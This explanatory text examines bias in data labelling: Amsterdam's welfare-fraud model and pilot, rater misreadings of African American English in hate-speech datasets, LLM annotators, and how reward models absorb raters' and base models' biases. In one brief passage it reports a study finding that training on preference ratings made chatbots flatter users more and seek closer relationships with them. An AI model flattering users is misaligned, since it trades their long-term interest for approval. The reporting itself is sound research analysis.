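| Western, merited investigation | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones merited investigation, so an input that correlated with nationality helped to predict the label. After weighting, the share was 50% in both groups, and an input that indicated only nationality no longer helped. The city needed to know people's nationality to set the weights, but the model could then score applicants without it.

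On the test applications, reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants before reweighting, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often before the project.

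The model also flagged more people than intended, and it was not much better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The weights corrected a pattern in old investigations, and if the pattern among applicants in the summer of 2023 was different, the correction could have gone too far. Chance may also have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The pilot therefore gives good reason to doubt that the repair was reliable, but weaker evidence of a lasting bias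 against women or Dutch nationals.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it.

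The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, had opposed the project long before there were any results. The city presented its plan in the autumn of 2021 and, after members criticized it, used fewer inputs and left out age. The Council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. De Koning thought the group would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in it.

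Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned officials in a letter that balancing the data by migration background could leave a model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes. The city's tests could not have ruled this out, since they looked at one characteristic at a time. The city also missed a related failure, the wider gap for parents.

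Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whom the city itself had found to be biased. His objection is a strong reason not to treat the old process as neutral, but the pilot gave the city little reason to think the model would be fairer. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the Council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, burdensome reporting rules and its distrust of recipients. Bodaar, who had helped to start the project, told the reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again.

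### Dutch risk profiling in 2026

In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and said public bodies should stop using them immediately, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026). Van Trigt also notes that there is little evidence that the algorithms work. Amsterdam's pilot supports that point, though Rotterdam's figures suggest a modest benefit.

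Dutch authorities have so far relied more on guidance and disclosure, such as a national framework for algorithms and a public register. In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported that municipalities often did not know about the framework, that it was too complex, and that the register's entries were incomplete.

De Zwart had suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Since 2022 the national benefits service has used one for a similar purpose. The service uses it to identify parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser before they get into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the algorithm had identified.

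Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that Dienst Toeslagen was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, although the national audit office had found serious flaws in May 2025. One flaw was that staff who look for misuse of benefits could also read advisers' notes of their conversations with parents.

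## Raters who misread African American English

Researchers pay people to label thousands of posts, then train classifiers on the labels to find hate speech on social networks. A Rotterdam official reviewing someone's benefits could ask for bank statements, but there are no such records for checking whether a tweet is offensive, so the label is the opinion of the people who read it.

Many of these raters misjudge African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

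### The labelling task

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the most widely used hate speech datasets. The researchers collected about 25,000 tweets, each containing at least one word or phrase that internet users had identified as hate speech. Workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid jobs, labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them to consider the context, and warned that no single word, however offensive, necessarily made a tweet hate speech. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority label was hate speech for 5% of the tweets and offensive but not hate speech for 76%.

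Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected five judgements on each of 80,000 tweets, most of them chosen at random. Pay started at five cents for ten tweets. In early rounds the workers often confused "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the researchers merged the three into "abusive" and kept "hateful", "spam" and "normal". Their definition of abusive language included rude language with profanity that can "show intense emotion", so a worker who followed it closely might have labelled friendly swearing abusive. Venezuelans made up 48% of the workers and Americans 9.8%, so probably few of them grew up hearing African American English.

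### Dialect and the "offensive" label

Tweets aren't labeled by dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that other researchers had built from about 60 million tweets with known locations and census figures on who lived in each area. The model learned which words were typical of which groups, and it estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African American English or "white-aligned" English. It uses only the tweet's words, and many Black Americans don't use the dialect in every context, or at all.

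In the 2017 dataset, the estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the data from Founta and colleagues, it correlated with "abusive" at 0.35. Its correlation with "hate speech" in the 2017 data was slightly negative, at −0.06, so the workers may have followed the warning about single words for that label and put the dialect's swearwords under "offensive" instead.

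Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among test tweets that the raters had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the 2017 data wrongly labelled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. For both the 46.3% and the 94.3% to be correct, the raters must have labelled at least 88% of the test tweets in African American English offensive, so a classifier could score well by labelling nearly all of them offensive. The 46.3% is therefore based on a fairly small number of tweets.

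The pattern also appeared in tweets outside the two datasets. The table gives the average probability each classifier assigned to its main negative label.

| Training data and label | New tweets grouped by | Black or African American English | White or white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset, "offensive" | Estimated dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| 2017 dataset, "offensive" | Author's stated race | 20.0% | 13.5% |
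| Founta and colleagues, "abusive" | Estimated dialect | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Founta and colleagues, "abusive" | Author's stated race | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The comparison by stated race is useful because it doesn't depend on the dialect model, which may rely on some of the same words as the classifiers.

These gaps show bias only if tweets in the dialect are no more offensive on average than other tweets, an assumption Sap and colleagues state explicitly. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets and found gaps in all of them, but could not rule out real differences in how often each group posted abuse. When they compared only tweets containing the same slur or insult, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Word choice therefore explains much of the difference, though a classifier can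 still be unfair if it treats a word as an insult when the speaker didn't mean it as one.

They also blame the way researchers found the tweets. The 2017 team searched for words from a list, and some of the most common were everyday words in African American English, so the dialect was over-represented in the data. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even a classifier trained on perfect labels may learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse, and proposes changing the training procedure so that the classifier relies less on signs of dialect.

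### Telling raters about the dialect

To test whether the raters contributed to the problem, Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the job marketplace that ImageNet's makers had used. About three quarters of the workers were white. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet with a note on its author's likely race. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

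| Information given | Offensive to someone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to the rater: yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Since the tweets were the same in all three groups, the fall from 42.5% can't come from differences in what people post. It is good evidence that labels depend on what raters know or assume about the speaker. The reason is less clear, because the second and third groups also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and saw two examples that are harmless in African American English. Some raters may have learned about the dialect, while others may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming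 prejudiced.

### How a majority vote loses the better-informed answer

Suppose five raters read "I saw his ass yesterday". Two know African American English and vote "not offensive", and the other three vote "offensive". The majority label is "offensive", so the two informed votes have no effect on a classifier trained on that label, which is trained on the sentence in the same way as on a threat that all five raters had labeled offensive.

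Suppose the raters label many harmless tweets of this kind. Those who know the dialect never call one offensive. Each of the others calls a tweet offensive 70% of the time, independently of the other raters.

| Raters out of five who know the dialect | Harmless tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| One | 65% |
| Two | 34% |
| Three or more | 0% |

With two informed raters, for example, the majority label is "offensive" only if all three other raters vote that way, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34% of cases.

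A single uninformed rater would be wrong about 70% of the tweets, so a majority vote among five of them would make the labels worse. Researchers who use a majority vote to remove careless mistakes may strengthen a misunderstanding that most of their raters share. Voting helps when most raters are usually right. For example, if each were wrong only 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong 16% of the time. But if one rater in ten knew the dialect and the website assigned raters at random, fewer than 1% of tweets would get a majority who knew it.

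Split votes are common in the real datasets. In the 2017 data, all the raters agreed on only about two thirds of the tweets. Founta and colleagues report that about 7.5% of their labels were assigned on just two votes out of five.

### Attitudes that predict a rater's labels

Raters can mislabel posts out of prejudice as well as ignorance of a dialect. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 US workers to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, such as denial that racial inequality exists. Workers who scored high on it rated anti-Black posts, such as "Where is white history month?", as much less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so these beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between raters.

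Raters who held the same beliefs were also more likely to call posts in African American English racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. These beliefs did not predict whether raters found those posts offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, reports the results for anti-Black posts and for the dialect side by side, but the evidence that racist raters overlook racism is much stronger than the evidence that they misread the dialect.

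The five dialect posts in that study contained no swearing, which may have hidden some of the effect. In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. A rater's own race made no detectable difference to ratings of the dialect in either study.

Raters may also be answering different questions. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) describes interviews with nine Mechanical Turk workers who had labelled tweets for misogynistic hate speech. One argued that people should be able to say things even if others find them offensive, which is an opinion about what speech to permit rather than what a tweet means. Another wanted definite evidence that the tweet's author hated someone.

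### Stereotypes about the people under attack

Besides the speaker's dialect, a rater's view of the group that a post mentions can affect the label. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 US adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for qualities such as friendliness and intelligence, and then to label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point that participants gave a group for intelligence on an eight-point scale, they labelled about 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech. Someone who put a group at the top of the scale would therefore apply the label about 23% more often than someone who put it at the bottom.

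The researchers next examined 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 trained research assistants had labelled. Despite their training, the assistants did not agree much. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second measure, better suited to rare labels, gave 0.67.

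This time Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes by how close each group's name was to words for competence and warmth in a word embedding. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups far from those words. But their majority labels showed the opposite pattern from the first study, with more hate labels on posts about groups stereotyped as incompetent. The assistants may have been trained to look out for common targets, or Gab users may have attacked those groups more.

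Finally, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels, 100 times each. All three flagged harmless posts as hate speech more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. One kind flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only about 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The results for missed hate speech were inconsistent.

Two of the classifiers were built on language models, which could have learned the stereotypes in pretraining. The third used only word counts from the Gab posts and showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so pretraining can't fully explain it. But this doesn't prove that the assistants' stereotypes caused the errors, because if most posts containing "bisexual" are hateful, a classifier can learn to treat the word as evidence of hate even when every label is right.

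### What each remedy costs

Better instructions are the cheapest remedy, and the experiment with dialect labels suggests that they can change ratings quickly. But to add those labels, a developer must first estimate the dialect of every post, and will sometimes be wrong. Telling raters an author's likely race means guessing the race of people who never disclosed it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, also warns that such prompts can strengthen raters' prejudices.

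Another option is to hire raters who know the dialect, but they may be hard to find. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who don't speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk. Hiring by race is a poor substitute for testing raters' knowledge of the dialect, since Black and white raters gave the dialect posts similar ratings. Small teams also limit how varied the raters can be. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, used six labellers living in Germany, five white and one Asian.

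Expertise in feminism or anti-racism may not make raters less biased. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber tested five datasets, one of which had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists. A classifier trained on that dataset still flagged 2.3% of tweets by likely Black authors as sexist, compared with 1.2% of tweets by likely white authors. The researchers suggest that activists may have similar biases to other raters. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the activists labeled tweets that other researchers had collected using 17 search terms, and the choice of tweets could have produced the gap.

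Developers could instead keep every rater's label. Osborne, Omrani and Dehghani (2023), in *The Sins of the Parents Are to Be Laid Upon the Children*, warn that the way engineers combine raters' answers can erase the views of under-represented raters. Davani and colleagues describe methods that predict each rater's answer separately, or that group raters who tend to agree. These methods need many labels from each person. The Gab assistants labelled about 5,100 posts each on average, but a model can learn little about a worker who labels only ten tweets.

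A platform that keeps the individual votes must still decide which posts to remove. In the invented example with one informed rater, removing only tweets that at least four of the five raters called offensive would cut the share of harmless tweets removed from 65% to 24%. But the same rule would leave a racist post up if two raters failed to see the racism, which is more likely if they hold racist beliefs. A platform could give more weight to people who know the dialect when it judges posts in that dialect, and to members of the target group when it judges attacks on them. It would then have to decide whose judgement counts. Relying on a majority vote also involves that decision, but less openly. Developers face a similar choice when raters disagree about a chatbot's answers.

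### Language models as raters

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to label data. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, between January and March 2026. Törnberg created 20 messages in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and asked each model whether the message was toxic and whether it was angry. Törnberg used another 15 pairs, in which people introduced themselves, to test other judgements.

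| Judgement | Average change when the text was in African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +9 percentage points | 18 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |

The result for tone is the hardest to interpret, because a model's output might reflect how employers usually expect people to write. That explanation doesn't apply to toxicity, because the two versions had the same content. The models therefore err in the same direction as human raters. Törnberg did not give the messages to human raters, so the experiment can't show whether models make the error more or less often than people. The dialect texts were also created for the test, so the gap may be larger or smaller for real tweets.

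Names had much smaller effects than dialect. When Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, 18 of the 19 models judged people with Black names to be aggressive more often than people with white names. The difference averaged about one percentage point and was statistically significant in only one model. All 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid discriminating by name, which is easy to test for, but done little to change their reaction to dialect.

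Comparing a model's labels with a sample of human labels, the usual safeguard, won't expose the problem if the human raters misread the dialect too. A better check is to give the model the same message in two dialects and compare its labels, much as Collier changed one applicant's details at St George's.

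## Preference ratings and the models trained on them

Chatbot developers also rely on raters, but usually ask them to compare answers rather than label each one. A request for advice or a short story has no single correct answer, so the raters' choices define what counts as a good one. Training on these comparisons builds those choices into the chatbot, along with any assumptions behind them.

### From comparisons to a chatbot's answers

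A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the developer trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that a rater prefers X to Y = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

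The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 80% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, this process approximates a simple rule:

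new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × r)

The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that X and Y are the only possible answers and that the chatbot was equally likely to give either. After training, X is 4^β times as likely as Y:

| β | Probability of X, which 80% of raters prefer | Probability of Y, which 20% prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
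| 2 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% |

When β is 1, the chatbot gives each answer as often as raters prefer it. When β is 3, an answer preferred by 20% of raters appears only about 1.5% of the time, even though the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly. The reward model records the minority's choices as a smaller gap between the answers' scores, but the last stage nearly eliminates the minority's answer from the chatbot's output. A majority vote on labels discards the minority's choices earlier, before training begins.

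The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the chatbot had started out nine times as likely to give Y as X, Y would still have a 12% probability with a β of 3.

Biased ratings can have a large effect on a model trained on them. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ended each answer with a signature and gave 60 simulated raters biases about the names. When two answers differed only in the name, the answer signed with a name typical of Black Americans won 67% of the votes. A small language model used such names about half the time before training on the votes and 99% of the time afterwards. The researchers chose the direction of the bias, so this result is evidence about the training method, not about the attitudes of real raters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model but aims for the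 same ideal result as training with one.

Some biases in a reward model don't affect training that compares only answers to the same prompt, because this training uses only the differences between their scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a recent reward model scored the same answer about 0.24 higher when the prompt indicated a white person or a man. The extra 0.24 raises the score of every answer to that prompt equally, so the differences stay the same. The bias could still matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example to choose which conversations to train on.

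### Who the raters were

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that most were English speakers living in the United States or South-East Asia. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Base models tended to match people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes.

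The comparison couldn't show that the raters had passed on their own opinions, because OpenAI had also given them instructions and trained its models on example answers, and either could have contributed to the shift. Those models are also now several generations old.

Public preference data seldom records who the raters were, but PRISM, a dataset from 2024, does. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how PRISM's creators recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person filled in a detailed profile, wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave, and then talked to several of 21 language models and rated their answers. The researchers recruited 300 people each for Britain and the United States to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, so these two countries supplied at least 40% of the raters.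 The whole sample was disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking.

Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. Another was the same model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and a third was also trained on each participant's individual preferences. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. People preferred both chatbots trained on PRISM ratings to the other two, but individual training added little improvement over training on the pooled ratings.

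This suggests that pooling ratings does little harm to the average participant, although it could still harm a small group a lot. The study also found that training on raters' preferences made the chatbots flatter users more and seek closer relationships with them. People liked this in a short conversation but might not benefit from it in the long run.

### Holding everything constant except the raters

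To measure the raters' influence, researchers need to train the same model on different people's ratings of the same answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They estimated that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

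The team then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced text about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white people's instead of Black people's, raised emotional awareness by just under 5 points.

These differences are good evidence that raters' views affect a model, because the prompts, the answers and the base model were the same. But the differences are fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by about 24 points compared with no training, so whether the raters were men or women mattered much less than whether ratings were used at all. Raters also disagreed widely within each group, and their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

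Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. A higher score for emotional awareness therefore means that the text better fit that model's standard, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. The experiment shows that the ratings changed the output, but it can't show that white participants were better judges of emotional awareness.

### Opinions and stereotypes with high rewards

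Researchers can also examine the reward model directly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from US opinion surveys and recorded the score for each possible answer. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population of respondents, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Overall similarity to people's answers depended mostly on the model, but the groups matched best were largely the same across models, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and were also relatively close to people with incomes below $30,000.

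This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained chatbots. The models were different, but the method may also explain part of the contrast. If a reward model gives every answer almost the same score, converting the scores produces a nearly even split, which will resemble the opinions of any group whose members disagree. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a reward model favours a group's opinions.

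The tests of stereotypes are easier to interpret. StereoSet offers three ways to continue a sentence. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", one option describes him as a pacifist, another describes him as probably a terrorist with bombs, and the third is an irrelevant remark about a dog. Two of the seven models tended to give the stereotyped option the highest score, while three showed no clear preference even between sensible and irrelevant options. On another test, BBQ, the right answer is sometimes that the text doesn't identify who committed a crime. One model, Beaver, never gave that answer the highest score. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women.

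Elle's results show that reward models can favour stereotypes. The seven models differed in preference data, base model and size, so the results do not show where the stereotypes came from.

### The same ratings on two base models

A reward model is usually an existing language model that a developer has modified to produce a score and then trained on preference data. It therefore starts with whatever it learned from its pretraining text, which was written for other purposes. Christian and colleagues investigated how much of that remains after the preference training.

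Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half about the worst, and recorded the score for every word in each model's vocabulary. They then compared two sets of words that psychologists use to study values. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

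Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing. One developer trained a Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

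The difference between Gemma and Llama models was moderate. For Gemma models, the ten highest-scoring words included an average of five about relationships (communion) and none about achievement (agency). The averages for Llama models were 3.67 and 2.33, so relationship words still outnumbered achievement words.

The same difference appeared in the underlying language models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma model gave to the two sets of words, and found the pattern both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only been pretrained. In all 21 pairings of tuned Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, "Freedom" was relatively more likely from the Llama model and "Love" from the Gemma model.

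Finally, the researchers trained new reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the gap, but a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

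Even that may not be enough for other models. Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion words even more than Gemma models did, and the gap between them and both Llama and Gemma models remained after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write and may also have preserved its preferences.

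The raters can't have caused the gap between the models in the retraining experiment, because both models learned from the same choices. The experiment alone doesn't prove that pretraining caused it, though, because the researchers started from versions that Meta and Google had already tuned. The evidence for pretraining is that the versions from before this tuning showed the same pattern. The study didn't identify which texts were responsible, although other researchers had done so for science and gender in the *New York Times* articles.

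In the formula for feedback training, the base model affects the new chatbot through the starting probabilities. The results show that it also affects the reward if the developer builds the reward model from the same base. The chatbot could therefore keep much of the preference it inherited from the base model even if the developer replaced every rater.

Reward training can add its own distortion. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied features such as jargon and vague wording. In the preference data they examined, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much jargon they used. Reward models trained on the preference data disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of these pairs, mostly because they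 favoured jargon too often.

Adding training pairs reduced disagreement across all five features from 39.4% to 32.5%. In each added pair, the version with jargon, padding or another such feature was marked as worse. None of the features concerns a social group, but a weak link between a group and good ratings could grow in the same way.

### Biases that cancel in the average

Agency and communion are values, and a preference for one isn't a stereotype about anybody. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested stereotypes directly in 27 models, five of them in detail. They used 2,123 pairs from StereoSet in which one sentence fitted a stereotype and the other contradicted it. The results for Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, look almost perfectly balanced until they are divided by type:

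| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Sentence against the stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Occupation | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model favoured sentences that went against racial and religious stereotypes but also sentences that fitted gender and occupational ones, and these opposite biases cancelled out in the total. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 significantly favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the reverse. On race, seven leaned towards the stereotype and seven against it. The religion figures are the least certain because they rest on only 78 pairs.

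Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared these results with scores on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models recognise good answers. Higher-scoring models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), but not gender stereotypes (−0.37, which could be due to chance). This may be because preference data discourages racial and religious stereotypes but does little about others.

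The paper's own analysis makes that explanation less certain. Among models built on the same family of base models, the correlations for race and religion disappeared. A model's base family was a better predictor of how well it avoided stereotypes than its RewardBench score was. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding, but developers who use the same base model often share preference data too. Retraining several base models on the same ratings and repeating the StereoSet test would help separate the influence of the base model from that of the preference data.

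WinoGender, a different test of gender bias, gave conflicting results. It compares pairs of sentences about people at work that differ only in the pronoun. Skywork-8B favoured the male version in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B favoured the female version in 65%. ArmoRM-8B was almost exactly balanced, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet of the five models. ArmoRM-8B's two results are compatible, because a model that favours "he" for half the occupations and "she" for the other half looks balanced overall.

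Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model less useful. InternLM2-7B avoided them more than the other four models, but in 56% of pairs it scored an irrelevant sentence higher than a relevant, stereotyped one. Its apparent fairness also depended on the wording of the task. When the researchers explicitly told it to judge continuations of the text, it favoured relevance like the others, but it also began to favour stereotypes.

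StereoSet names groups openly, so it can't reveal prejudice that appears only in response to a cue such as dialect. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also did not train chatbots with these reward models, so they did not test the effect on answers. But *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports such an effect in image generators, where optimising pictures for reward scores sexualised women disproportionately and reduced demographic diversity.

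### Choosing or simulating other raters

If the available raters don't resemble the public, a developer can choose a more representative group from among them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose raters with the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 PRISM raters, the lottery selected 145 who approximately matched US adults on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, religion and education. The researchers trained one model on this panel's ratings, another on everyone's, and a third on everyone's ratings with each rater weighted by their chance of selection.

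GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that a separate group of about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The panel's model beat the one trained on all raters in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model did so in only 52.0%.

That difference makes it harder to judge how much representative raters help. The weights represent the average of all the panels the lottery could have chosen, so both methods should have worked about equally well if representativeness were the main reason for the improvement. The chosen panel may have produced a better model by chance. That model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the others, although the ranking stayed the same when the researchers shortened its training. Only 56 of the 145 panel members had taken part in PRISM's US study. The others matched American quotas for characteristics such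 as age or religion but mostly lived in Britain and other countries.

A cheaper option is to have a language model stand in for the missing raters. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of their 530 participants. It ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order, but it predicted an individual's choices much less accurately than that person's own earlier choices did. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes a similar failure when models rated politeness. Giving a model a demographic profile changed its ratings, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved them in the direction in which the group's real ratings differed from the average.

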